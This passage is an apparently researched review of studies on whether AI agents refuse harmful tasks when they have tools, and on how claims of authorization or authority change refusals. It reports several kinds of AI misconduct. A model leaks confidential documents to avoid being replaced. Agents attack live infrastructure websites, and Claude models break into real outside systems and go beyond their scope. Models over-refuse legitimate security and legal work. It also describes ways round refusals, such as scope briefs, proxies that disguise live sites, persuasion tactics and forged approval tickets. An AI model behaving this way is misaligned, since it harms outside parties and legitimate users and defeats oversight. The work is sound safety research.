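|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first three models, calls on harmful requests fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 points, while calls on harmless requests stayed at 95% or more. Llama 3.2 3B improved by 36.2 points but stopped fetching pages for about a fifth of the harmless requests. The training failed in the last three models. Qwen produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and the other two stopped using the tool.

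Of these studies, this one most directly tests whether learning to refuse in writing carries over to tool calls, and its results count against the strong claim that such training has no effect on them. After training only on written refusals, three of the models made far fewer harmful calls, but they still fetched the page for 28% to 51% of the harmful requests.

The evidence is thin. Nawal and colleagues trained each model once, with the same settings, so a second run might give different results, and better settings might have prevented the three failures. The harmless test was also easy, because the user always asked for a summary of a page. An agent that passes it might still refuse legitimate requests that look risky, the over-refusal that matters for security work. The tool could only read, so the result may not extend to tools that make payments or delete files.

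Measuring how much of the training transferred would also require comparing the drop in tool calls with the rise in chat refusals. Nawal and colleagues propose a further comparison of three copies of a model, each given the same amount of training: one learns from written refusals, one from examples of declining to make a call, and one from both.

The order of training may explain why the models' original refusal training left such large gaps, even though written refusals can transfer to tool calls. Here the written refusals came last, whereas a developer may teach refusal first and tool use later, or mix the two, which could weaken the link between refusing in text and not making the call. None of these studies tests this explanation.

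### When the harmful output is still text

If the gap arose only because models learn to refuse in words, it should disappear when the harmful output is a written answer. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, 2026) tested 11 models that can process images. The tools only helped the models examine a picture, for example by zooming in or reading the text in it. A typical harmful request paired a picture of someone picking a pocket with a question about how to do it.

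All 11 models refused less often when they had tools. Refusal rates fell by 5.7 points on average, with drops ranging from 2.3 for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. These are small compared with the drops for some browser agents. But refusal training on text should have covered this kind of answer, so a difference between writing and acting can't be the whole explanation.

The tools' results were not the main cause either. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, the failure rate hardly changed (34.2% compared with 34.0%). They suggest the harmful request gets lost among the intermediate steps. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6%, which fits that explanation, but a reminder might also help a model without tools.

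Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied harmful actions that no user had requested. They gave Qwen2.5-32B a goal that it could protect only by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential documents to avoid being replaced. Across 94 such dilemmas, the probability of the harmful option was 37.5% when the model had to pick one of two labeled answers. The model chose the harmful action in 47.8% of responses when it described its next step freely, and in 73.8% when it had to respond with a tool call.

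Those figures come from separate prompts, so they do not show the model rejecting an option and then taking it. When Jaipersaud and Creager put a choice and a tool call in the same transcript, using shorter prompts, the two nearly always matched. The model made the harmful call about 98% of the time after choosing the harmful option and about 3% of the time after choosing to refuse. It had only two tools, one to do the harm and one to decline, so its decision was simpler than an agent's usually is. Still, making an explicit decision before the call may prevent some of the contradictions that Nawal and colleagues observed. That would fit the earlier result for GPT-4o and GPT-5 with a safety-reasoning step in the scaffold.

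More realistic agent settings did not always increase harm. When Qwen had to search a simulated mailbox to discover the dilemma, it took the harmful action in 2.8% of runs. In 84% of runs it neither took the action nor refused, so the low rate mostly reflects unfinished tasks.

### Authorization claims in these studies

Most of these experiments do not test authorization claims. Rodríguez and colleagues, Nawal and colleagues, Jaipersaud and Creager, and Takehi and colleagues do not include such a claim as a condition. The four conditions in Takehi and colleagues' test vary only access to tools and the format of the prompt.

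Cartagena and Teixeira come closer. Their seven scenarios include one in which the user poses as someone with authority, one that combines an assigned persona with a statement that the agent has administrator access, and one that is a plain direct request. Comparing the impersonation scenario with the direct request would give a rough estimate of how much the claim affects agents, but the published rates combine all seven scenarios. The scored runs are public, so someone could probably make the comparison without new experiments. That comparison would still lack a chat condition, and the claim would not be the only difference, because the impersonation scenario also demands immediate access.

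Gupta and colleagues come closest to testing harmful requests with and without a claim of authorization, both in chat and with tools. They wrote each request in four styles, one of which gives a justification or a role. In two published examples of that style, the user claims to be a senior doctor or a company's top lawyer with special access. Each model received 96 harmful requests in chat and 96 with tools, covering all four styles in both settings. That is enough to estimate roughly whether a claim of authorization has a different effect with tools than in chat. However, the published results combine the four styles, and it is unclear how many of the justifications include a claim of authorization.

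The benchmark's scoring could also miss cases in which the agent itself makes a false claim of authorization. Some tools require an approval ticket, and the software marks a call as unsafe if the agent omits the ticket or openly writes in its place that the check was skipped. An agent that invented a plausible ticket number would pass that rule.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares chat and agents more cleanly. It gives the model a single task, a transfer of funds, with the same prompts, policies and system instructions, both with and without working tools. It also examines how pressures on the model interact with access to tools. If one of those pressures were a claim of approval, the study would cover all four combinations of tools or no tools with a claim or no claim, but its stated aim is to isolate the effect of the tools.

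A limited search found no study that reports all four cells, but the design used by Nawal and colleagues could provide them. They split 147 harmful requests into a topic, a requested action and a specific detail, then replaced or removed each part separately. Making the action neutral changed the rate of tool calls by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. When they kept the harmful topic but asked for help with a protective or educational task, six of the seven models fetched the page almost every time. This shows that the decision to call a tool depends heavily on what the user says they want to do, but it doesn't show the effect of a claim, because the task itself changed. An experimenter could add a claim of permission as a fourth part, leave the requested action unchanged, and run every version with and without the tool.

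## Authorization claims in chat

In chat, an authorization claim can lower or raise compliance. Students defending computer systems got more refusals when they mentioned their authorization, and small models refused more harmless questions when the user claimed to be a lawyer. But three newer models gave more help with making controlled drugs when the request came from a famous scientist instead of a stranger. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies differ in what the user claims and in whether the request is harmful.

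### Student defenders with real permission

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, by Campbell, Kale and colleagues, uses 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In this US contest, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The contest permits the students' work, so every refusal counts as an over-refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall.

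Software marked a prompt as containing an authorization claim if it included certain words, such as "authorized" or the competition's initials. The models refused 21.8% of these prompts and 11.6% of the others. They refused 30.5% of prompts with attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of prompts without it. The refusal rate was highest, at 50.0%, for prompts with both an authorization claim and attack vocabulary, compared with 28.7% for prompts with attack vocabulary alone.

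The 50.0% is very uncertain because it is based on so few prompts. The published rates are consistent with about 118 prompts that used attack vocabulary, of which only about ten also claimed authorization. The models refused about five of those ten, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 76%, a range that includes the 28.7%.

The gap between 21.8% and 11.6% is more reliable, but it still depends on only about 110 to 140 prompts that contain a claim, and the labels are rough. The word list includes "our network" and "competition", which don't state permission, and "defender", which would also match a question about Microsoft's Defender antivirus program.

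The refusal labels also came from matching phrases. When three of the researchers labeled 200 responses by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the software counted 50%. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", so the software would have counted a full answer as a refusal if it described a suspicious file in those words. It would have done the same for a full answer that warned the method could be misused for something. If authorization claims lead to more such warnings, part of the difference in refusal rates with and without those claims reflects more cautious answers rather than withheld help.

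The students also chose when to mention their authorization, and they may have done so mainly when a request sounded suspicious. The models may therefore have refused because of the request and not the claim. To check this, the researchers had a language model rewrite the prompts without the authorization claim, keeping the technical content and any attack vocabulary. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This removed about four fifths of the gap between prompts with and without the claim, which suggests that the claim itself caused most of the gap.

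The rewording test has its own weaknesses. The drop is about ten prompts. The researchers say they rephrased refused prompts, and if they did not also rerun the prompts the models answered, the refusal rate could only fall. The models might also have answered some refused prompts on a second try without any rewording. In the one published example, the rewritten prompt replaces the competition with a "challenge" and still gives a harmless purpose, so the example compares two justifications rather than a justification with none.

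The researchers offer two explanations for the extra refusals. A justification may signal that the request is sensitive, which makes the model more careful. Or models may have learned to distrust authorization language because attackers often use it in jailbreaks. The rewording test supports both equally, since either would make refusals fall once the claim was removed. It counts against the idea that students merely attached claims to requests that the models would have refused anyway. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could add a sentence admitting that the request sounds suspicious, without claiming permission. If refusals rose just as much, the first explanation would be more likely.

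Authorization claims also seem to matter much less than the rest of the prompt. The researchers trained classifiers to rank prompts by how likely the models were to refuse them. A classifier given only the labels for attack vocabulary and authorization ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 57% of the time, barely better than the 50% from guessing. A classifier given a numerical representation of the whole prompt did so 83% of the time.

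Campbell, Kale and colleagues expect security agents to have the same problem, because companies often describe an agent's authorized role in its system prompt. But they are extrapolating from chat. Tests of security agents that receive a written scope are better evidence.

### Claims to be a lawyer or a doctor

Users may mention their profession, as they may claim permission, to show that a request is legitimate, though having a profession is not the same as having permission. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such claims on four small open models, using 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, on topics such as violence and illegal activity. Each model received every prompt as written, then again with an opening in which the user claimed to be a defense lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court,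 and again with a typical jailbreak opening telling the model that its restrictions did not apply. The table shows the refusal rates in English.

| Model | No opening | Defense lawyer | Supreme court counsel | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

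Only the opening changed, so a difference in the requests can't explain the increase in refusals, although it might explain the increase with the student defenders. Both legal roles clearly raised refusals in Llama, Gemma and Apertus, while Qwen rarely refused anything.

The size of the effect varies more than its direction. On one topic, Kucherenko and colleagues reworded the openings without changing the claimed role. Llama's results hardly changed, but Apertus's refusals for the defense lawyer rose from 34 to 57 out of 200 prompts. Language mattered even more. The supreme court role raised Apertus's refusals from 1.4% to 25.1% in French but only from 1.9% to 3.5% in German.

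The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, a task that a court's lawyers might do. With the supreme court role, Llama's refusal rate in English rose from 18.8% to 69.0%. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without the role.

Kucherenko and colleagues conclude that the claim of authority itself causes the increase. Their experiment can't quite establish this because it didn't include an opening of similar length about an unrelated job. Any mention of courts and lawyers might make a question about violence look more like one about a real crime, and any personal introduction might have some effect.

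One explanation for why models refused the student defenders is that stating a role resembles a jailbreak. If so, the jailbreak opening, which openly tries to switch off the restrictions, should cause even more refusals. It did in Llama, but Gemma and Apertus refused both legal roles more often than the jailbreak. This weakly favors the other explanation, that a justification marks the request as sensitive. The evidence is weak because a jailbreak can also succeed, and the refusals it prevents would offset those it causes.

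At first glance, one model seems to refuse less often when a user claims to be a doctor. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) gave three small models from 2024 a set of 11,712 prompts about food and eating disorders, 624 of which included a false claim of medical authority. Qwen2.5 7B fully refused 5.9% of the prompts with that claim and 52.4% of those with no false claim. The researchers conclude that the claim makes Qwen much more compliant.

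However, the two groups contain different requests. According to the study's prompt templates, the supposed doctors asked for food recommendations and meal plans, while most of the other prompts asked whether the user could eat a particular food. A fairer comparison is with all requests for recommendations and meal plans:

| Model | Refusals, doctor claim | Refusals, all such requests |
|---|---|---|
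| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4% | 72.1% |

The large drop in Qwen disappears, and all three models refuse slightly more often when users make the claim. Even these groups are not fully matched, because some of the other users didn't mention an eating disorder. The results of Pucci and colleagues are therefore poor evidence that claiming to be a doctor reduces refusals, and they don't clearly show that it increases them either.

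### Requests from a famous scientist

The clearest increase in compliance comes from a study of persuasion. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six controlled substances. They tested seven tactics from the psychology of persuasion, such as flattery and appeals to authority, and compared each with a control prompt of similar length and tone. With 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, tactic and prompt type, the total was

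3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500 = 126,000

A judge model scored answers as partial compliance if they named the ingredients but left out details such as amounts or temperatures, and as full compliance if they included those details. The headline rates count both. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% across all seven tactics, and from 25% to 35% for authority alone.

The authority prompts contain no claim of permission. They describe a scene with a famous scientist and a stranger, one of whom asks the model how to make the substance. An expert's prestige may be a reason to trust or defer to the person asking, but even an eminent security expert needs the owner's approval to attack a company's server. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026), which classifies the ways a prompt can pressure a model, also lists claims of status separately from endorsement by an authority.

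Expertise may not have caused the 10-point increase, because the scientist is also a familiar name and the control is a stranger, and models may help strangers less. In another pair of prompts, the person asking was either a stranger or a relative of the character the model was playing. Compliance rose from 23% for the stranger to 45% for the relative, who had no special expertise. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and requests involving a steroid, it rose from 6% to 66%, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work.

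With 9,000 conversations in each group, the 10-point increase has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. But those conversations cover only six substances and a narrow range of wordings, and Meincke and colleagues warn that the effects varied substantially with how they worded each tactic. Compliance also varied among the control prompts, which used no persuasion tactic and asked the same models about the same substances. It ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the scene or format around the request, a spread more than twice the average effect of a tactic.

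The researchers also chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, which left room for persuasion to change the outcome. The 35.3% is therefore not a typical rate for drug requests, and the same tactics may have less effect on requests that models nearly always refuse.

Newer models seem harder to persuade. In a preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the same tactics raised GPT-4o mini's compliance by 39 points, from 33.4% to 72.1%, compared with 16 points in the newer models. However, that study included a milder request, for the model to insult the user, so the models' age is not the only difference.

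Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that newer models sometimes detect a tactic, and that compliance then drops sharply. The researchers had to make some tactics less conspicuous, so the 16 points describe tactics already adapted to these models. A plain statement of authorization is not subtle, which may be one reason it can backfire.

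### Identity tests that the model writes itself

In the experiment by Abbas and Xu, all five models rejected a bare claim that the user was their developer, but three accepted it after grading a test they had written. The initial rejections are weaker evidence of caution than they seem. The opening message to the four models with a standard chat interface asked whether they could confirm the claim from the conversation alone, which makes "no" the obvious answer. The user then asked for ten test questions, and afterwards for a verdict of verified, not verified or cannot verify.

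Abbas and Xu prepared the answers without using the model under test, drawing on published information about each model family and general engineering explanations. Qwen responded that the answers went beyond public knowledge and welcomed the user back to the development team. Mistral's questions covered an undisclosed dataset and private evaluation metrics, and it accepted the answers as consistent with what a developer would know. Neither model had any record to check the answers against, so even harder questions would not have helped it distinguish true answers from plausible false ones.

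The new identity did not change the permissions that Abbas and Xu tested. For Llama 3.2, the evidence includes the model's behavior as well as its own description. After accepting the user as its developer, it still refused requests for server names, internal network addresses and API keys. These refusals offer limited reassurance, because Llama was running on an ordinary Windows computer and may have had no such secrets to reveal. It also claimed to see details of its hardware and settings, some of which did not match that computer.

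Abbas and Xu report only one outcome for each of five models. Even if the five were a random sample of models, three acceptances would be compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The researchers also didn't test whether a user accepted as a developer could get help with a harmful task that the model would otherwise refuse, so the experiment doesn't show whether the claim affects compliance.

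None of the models ran any tools. In an agent, a mistaken verdict could matter more, because the scaffold might save it in a summary or in long-term memory. The agent could later read that the user is a verified developer, with no sign that the only evidence was the model's own quiz. Abbas and Xu describe this risk but did not observe it.

### Why the results point in different directions

The table restates the results as the effects of the claims, with refusals converted to compliance. For Kucherenko and colleagues, it gives the range across models and legal roles in English, and for Pucci and colleagues, it uses the comparison with similar requests.

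| Study | What the user claims or implies | Request | Claim effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defensive Refusal Bias* | Permission or affiliation (true) | Legitimate | −10 points, or −8 in the rewording test |
| Kucherenko and colleagues | A legal profession | Harmless | 0 to −11 points |
| Pucci and colleagues | Medical authority (false) | Often unsafe | 0 to −3 points |
| Meincke and colleagues | A famous scientist is asking | Harmful | +10 points |

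The two studies in which claims clearly lowered compliance used only requests that a model should answer. Without a claim, the models already complied with 88% of the students' prompts and 89% to 98% of the harmless prompts in English, which left little room for an increase. Compliance with the drug requests, by contrast, started at 25% in the authority condition. The choice of requests therefore explains part of the disagreement between the studies.

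The same claim might reduce compliance with harmless requests and increase it with harmful ones. Adding a justification to an innocent-looking request may raise suspicion for the first time. If the request already looks dangerous, the justification adds only a reason to help. This explanation would fit the pattern in the table, but none of these studies tested it by adding the same claim to both kinds of request.

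The effect of a claim also varies by topic, even within one model. In French, the supreme court role raised Llama's refusal rate by 47 points on sexual topics, from 9% to 56%, but by 23 to 27 points on the other four topics. So a result about security or drugs may not apply to a request for someone's medical records.

The age of the models explains less. The student defenders used models from 2024, but Kucherenko and colleagues saw the same effect in Gemma 4, a 2026 model. The models they tested were all small, though, so it is unclear how the largest current models respond.

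Recent models can also respond to the same tactic in opposite ways. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a tactic in which the user makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for a smaller version. This raised compliance with the smaller request from 29.3% to 65.8% in Claude Opus 5, but lowered it by 15.5 to 23 points in GPT-5.6 sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, which has the same developer as Opus 5. Haiku 4.5 had, however, become more compliant under the tactics that Meincke and colleagues tested. The door-in-the-face tactic makes no claim of authority, but an average over several models could hide similar differences in how they respond to authorization claims.

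None of these studies adds a false claim of the owner's approval to a harmful chat request, so none measures the effect of such a claim. The 10-point drop among student defenders doesn't supply this missing cell of the four-cell comparison, because the students made legitimate requests and true claims. The drop measures how often models refused honest users, and an impostor making a harmful request might have fared better or worse.

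## Security agents given a scope and rules of engagement

Professional penetration testers usually work from a written brief that sets out the scope (which systems they may attack) and the rules of engagement (how they may attack them). Anyone can write such a brief without ever speaking to the system's owner. Jones and colleagues gave agents briefs of this kind, with the websites of power companies, public agencies, healthcare services and an airport as targets, and most of the agents almost never refused. Yet several of the same models had refused every time when given a shorter prompt to test crude practice pages under the same web addresses.

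### What was real and what was simulated

The benchmark has 29 tasks. For 20 of them, the researchers built a web page with a known security flaw, such as an airport parking form that reveals other customers' bookings. The other nine concern existing features of live websites. Many of the tasks are similar, because 12 of the 20 pages belong to the power sector, and six of those 12 are versions of one visitor forum.

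| Level | What the agent reached | Address it saw | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A bare page with a flaw | Local machine or real site | Find and exploit flaws |
| Medium | A real website with a flawed page added | Local machine or real site | Test the added feature only |
| Hard | An unmodified live website | Real site | Study one feature and plan a test |

At the medium level, the agent reached the website through a proxy, software that passes requests and responses between the two. The proxy fetched the organization's real pages and inserted links to the flawed page, which the researchers had styled to match. The agent could browse a power company's actual website, but the flaw it was looking for existed only on the researchers' server. The prompt allowed the agent to look around the whole site but attack only the added feature.

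At the hard level, everything was real, and the prompt barred the agent from exploiting anything. The agent had to write a plan for testing the feature and then wait for approval.

The researchers tested eight models from US companies, leaving out foreign ones because it is less clear how a foreign model should treat American infrastructure. All eight ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, in a mode that lets the agent act without asking for approval. Each model attempted each task five times, for 100 runs per model on the 20 pages and 45 on the nine live features.

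### Utility on the practice pages

Refusing is a mistake at the easy level, since the pages are only for practice. The researchers measure how useful an agent would be to a security team with the formula

U = P × (1 − R)

where P is the share of tasks the agent solves when the page has a local address, and R is the share it refuses when the same page appears under the real site's address. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of tasks and had a utility of 74%, so

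0.74 = P × (1 − 0.13)

which gives P = 0.85. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 gives 0.87, so it was about as skilled. But its utility was only 13%, because it refused 85% of the tasks.

The formula does not penalize helping to attack a live site, so an agent that never refuses gets the best score its skill allows. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro, attributing its high utility to a general reluctance to refuse rather than an understanding of its surroundings. They consider that reluctance a risk.

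### Refusals on practice pages and realistic sites

The next table compares refusal rates at the easy and medium levels when the agent saw the real site's address.

| Model | Easy: practice page, short prompt | Medium: realistic site, scope and rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | At most 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
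| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | At most 5% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | At most 5% |

The average refusal rate fell from 71% on harmless practice pages to about 11% on what looked like the working websites of critical infrastructure. A security team would want the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had made the fewest forbidden calls in Cartagena and Teixeira's simulated workplaces, went from refusing every run to refusing none.

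When Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 refused on the practice pages, they cited the main US law against hacking and noted that the address belonged to a live website. They evidently judged the page by its address. GPT-5.1 Codex gave the same one-line refusal every time.

The low refusal rates of Nova 2 Lite and Nemotron Super 120B are less worrying, since both often wrote malformed tool calls or stopped early. Nemotron's utility was 2% even though it refused only 3% of the practice tasks. The researchers considered the other six models skilled enough to do harm.

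### Whether the scope caused the drop

Jones and colleagues conclude that adding a scope and rules of engagement is a universal way past refusals. Their prompts do not isolate that effect. Both prompts describe the agent as a security researcher. At the easy level, the prompt asks it to explore the application, find flaws and exploit them as fully as possible. At the medium level, the prompt adds a scope and rules, but it also drops the demand for full exploitation and asks only for testing and a report. The target changed at the same time, from a bare page to a complete website. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the refusal rates that the researchers measured fill only two of four cells:

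| Target, shown under a real address | Short prompt | Prompt with scope and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bare practice page | 100% | Not tested |
| Realistic website | Not tested | 0% |

The 100-point difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it could come from the scope, the target, the wording of the task or some combination. It therefore does not count as a claim effect as defined earlier, which requires comparing the same task with and without the claim. The benchmark also has no chat condition, so it cannot show whether the same brief would have worked as well on a model without tools.

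An experimenter could safely run one of the untested combinations by adding only the scope and rules to the short prompt at the easy level, where every page is a dummy. If Sonnet's refusals then fell far below 100%, the added text would be the cause. Removing the rules at the medium level would be reckless, because the researchers included them there to keep agents from attacking the real parts of the websites.

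The hard-level prompt also contains a scope and rules, but it asks for a plan instead of a test. GPT-5.2 refused 13% of these runs, compared with 62% at the medium level, and six of the other seven models refused none. The researchers attribute the low rates largely to the milder task. Dropping the demand for full exploitation may likewise explain part of the fall in refusals between the easy and medium levels. The comparison is rough because the hard level also uses different features, and 13% of 45 runs is only six refusals.

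A scope suggests permission, but it also makes the request less dangerous, because it tells the agent to test one feature and leave everything else alone rather than exploit whatever it finds. Some drop in refusals would therefore be reasonable even if the agent ignored the implied permission. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could keep the scope but state that the owner has not approved the test. An agent that takes permission into account should then refuse.

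### The Wikipedia engineer

The medium prompt describes a professional assignment but doesn't state that the website's owner approved the test, so the agent has to infer the approval. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the self-described Wikipedia engineer mentioned earlier made a direct claim instead. The engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to test the login process on a staging site, where an organization tries out changes before release. Claude Code refused because it could not verify the user's job or the owner's authorization.

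The same objection applied to every target at the medium level, but Claude models never gave it as a reason to refuse there. Perhaps a direct claim makes a model consider whether it has permission, while a brief makes permission look settled. That would fit the result for student defenders in chat, who were refused more often when they said they were authorized. But the Wikipedia case is a single conversation, and it took place in Claude Code, while the benchmark ran Claude models in OpenAI's scaffold. Wikipedia is also a more famous target than a regional power company. Testing whether the form of the claim matters would require giving the same agent the same target with a direct claim, with a brief, and with neither.

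### Agents that recognized a live site and continued

Two of the benchmark's measurements relate to whether agents knew what they were testing. For the "awareness" score, a judge model determined only whether the agent had gathered information about the target before it chose to comply or refuse. For a separate "reality check", the researchers cut off each transcript just after the agent first fetched a page from the target, then asked the model whether the site seemed live or a test. The table shows how often each model identified the site as live.

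| Model | Hard: live site | Medium: real address | Medium: local address |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 98% | 98% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 85% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 82% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 74% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 75% | 73% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 61% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 25% | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 44% | 35% | 2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 identified the site as live in 85% of the medium runs and 95% of the hard ones but refused none of them, so a failure to recognize a live website can't explain its compliance. Like the earlier findings on agents' written reasoning and internal activity, this suggests that the failure occurs between recognizing a problem and refusing because of it.

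The answers still don't show what the agents were thinking at the time, because a model can answer correctly when researchers ask, even if it never considered the question during the task.

Jones and colleagues wanted agents to inspect the target, realize that it was live and then refuse. Agents did this in only 18 of the 800 medium runs with a real address. GPT-5.2 accounted for 13 of those runs, GPT-5.1 Codex for three, and the other six models together for two.

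Even GPT-5.2 made 49 of its 62 refusals before inspecting the site. In the 51 runs where it got past the initial request, it refused 13 times and continued 38 times (about 75%). Its high refusal rate therefore resembles its behavior on the practice pages, where it objected to the address, more than the behavior the researchers hoped to see.

The setup also gave agents some reason to doubt that the medium sites were live. The researchers had redirected each real address to their own proxy, which used a certificate they had signed themselves instead of one from a recognized authority, as a normal website would have. Checking certificates is one of the steps the researchers recommend, so an agent that followed their advice could have found good evidence of a test, mixed in with an organization's real pages. This may be why seven of the eight models identified the medium sites as live less often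 than the hard ones. The eighth did so equally often. An agent that found this evidence might have been sensible to continue.

That explanation fails at the hard level, which had no proxy. But the task there was only to study a public feature, write a plan and wait for approval. The researchers argue that the plan is still dangerous because a person could carry it out or give it to a less cautious model. They are right, but writing a plan is much less harmful than carrying out an attack, and many security professionals would expect an assistant to help with it. The hard level thus removes the medium level's ambiguity about the target, but its task is less serious.

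The last column of the reality check shows how strongly the address affects a model's judgment. The pages came from a real organization's website, but when they appeared under a local address, most models identified them as live in only 0% to 2% of runs. GPT-5.2 did best, at 15%. An attacker could therefore use a proxy to disguise a live site. The researchers call this another universal way to bypass refusals, although most of the models refused so rarely at the real address that a disguise could hardly lower the rate further.

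### The reasons agents gave afterwards

When an agent complied, the researchers showed the model the whole transcript and asked why it had performed the task. At the hard level, models most often cited the scope and rules of engagement. They also pointed out that they had only studied the site and written a plan. Nova 2 Lite, Nemotron Super 120B and Gemini 3 Flash tended to cite their assigned role as a security researcher. At the medium level, models often cited explicit authorization, although the prompt had only implied it, and they cited standard methodology in 44% of the explanations.

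These explanations are weak evidence that the scope caused the compliance. A model asked to explain a finished task is likely to cite the scope, the most obvious justification in the transcript, whether or not it affected the decision. In 69% of the hard-level explanations, the model invented a defensive purpose that the prompt never mentioned. The researchers also questioned only the agents that had complied. GPT-5.2 refused in 62% of its medium-level runs, all of which included the same kind of scope, so the scope alone doesn't guarantee compliance.

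Models raised doubts about authorization only after they had done the work. Claude models often added that the user should disregard their help if they were not authorized. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model to recognize that it might have assisted misuse, and it apologized and asked to see proof of authorization. These doubts could protect people only if an agent raised them before acting, and Jones and colleagues note that even then a user could easily forge the proof.

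### Judging the target as well as the words

The researchers propose that an agent first work out what kind of system its target is, for example by checking the target's certificate and the content of its pages. The agent would then weigh that evidence together with the user's stated intent before deciding.

The researchers sort targets into three groups by color. Green targets are obvious practice systems, where the agent should always help. Red targets belong to government, healthcare, the power grid or transport, and the agent should always refuse to test them. All other targets are yellow, and whether the agent should help depends on context. They describe this as a starting point for policymakers and security professionals to refine.

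The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that a ban on testing live systems would shut out legitimate testers. The yellow group, which covers most current security work, is meant to avoid such a ban. But the agent can't confirm by inspection that the owner of a yellow target agreed to a test, so it has to rely on the user's word again.

The objection applies fully to red targets. Hospitals and power companies also need penetration tests, and under this rule an agent would refuse even a tester with a signed contract. By the inequality given earlier, the rule makes sense if the harm from helping one liar outweighs the benefit of helping all the honest testers. That is plausible for the controls of a power grid but less so for an airport's parking page, which the benchmark puts in the same group because it sorts targets by sector rather than by what an attacker could do with them.

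Verification outside the conversation could give some legitimate testers access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a verification program. Passing this kind of check is much harder than claiming authorization in a prompt. However, it verifies who the customer is but not whether the owner of a particular website has agreed to a test, so an employee of a vetted security company could still write a false scope.

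Agents would also have to give more weight to what they observe than to what they have been told, or inspecting a target would help little. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders during security evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Nobody was trying to deceive them, but the untrue statement made an attack seem harmless, as a false pretext would.

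Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations. The scores Jones and colleagues report cover skill, refusal and inspection, but not whether agents stayed within their scope. A brief could therefore be more dangerous than those scores suggest if an agent treats it as permission to act but ignores the limits it sets.

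### Newer models in developers' own tests

The eight models in the benchmark are no longer the latest. Developers publish their own tests on newer models, but these measure agentic misuse, which is a different question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test with 61 malicious coding requests, such as writing malware, and 61 benign or dual-use requests (dual-use ones could serve attackers or defenders), such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Each model ran in Claude Code and received every request ten times. A separate test gave agents that operate a computer 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting data without permission.

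| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Benign and dual-use coding requests completed | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
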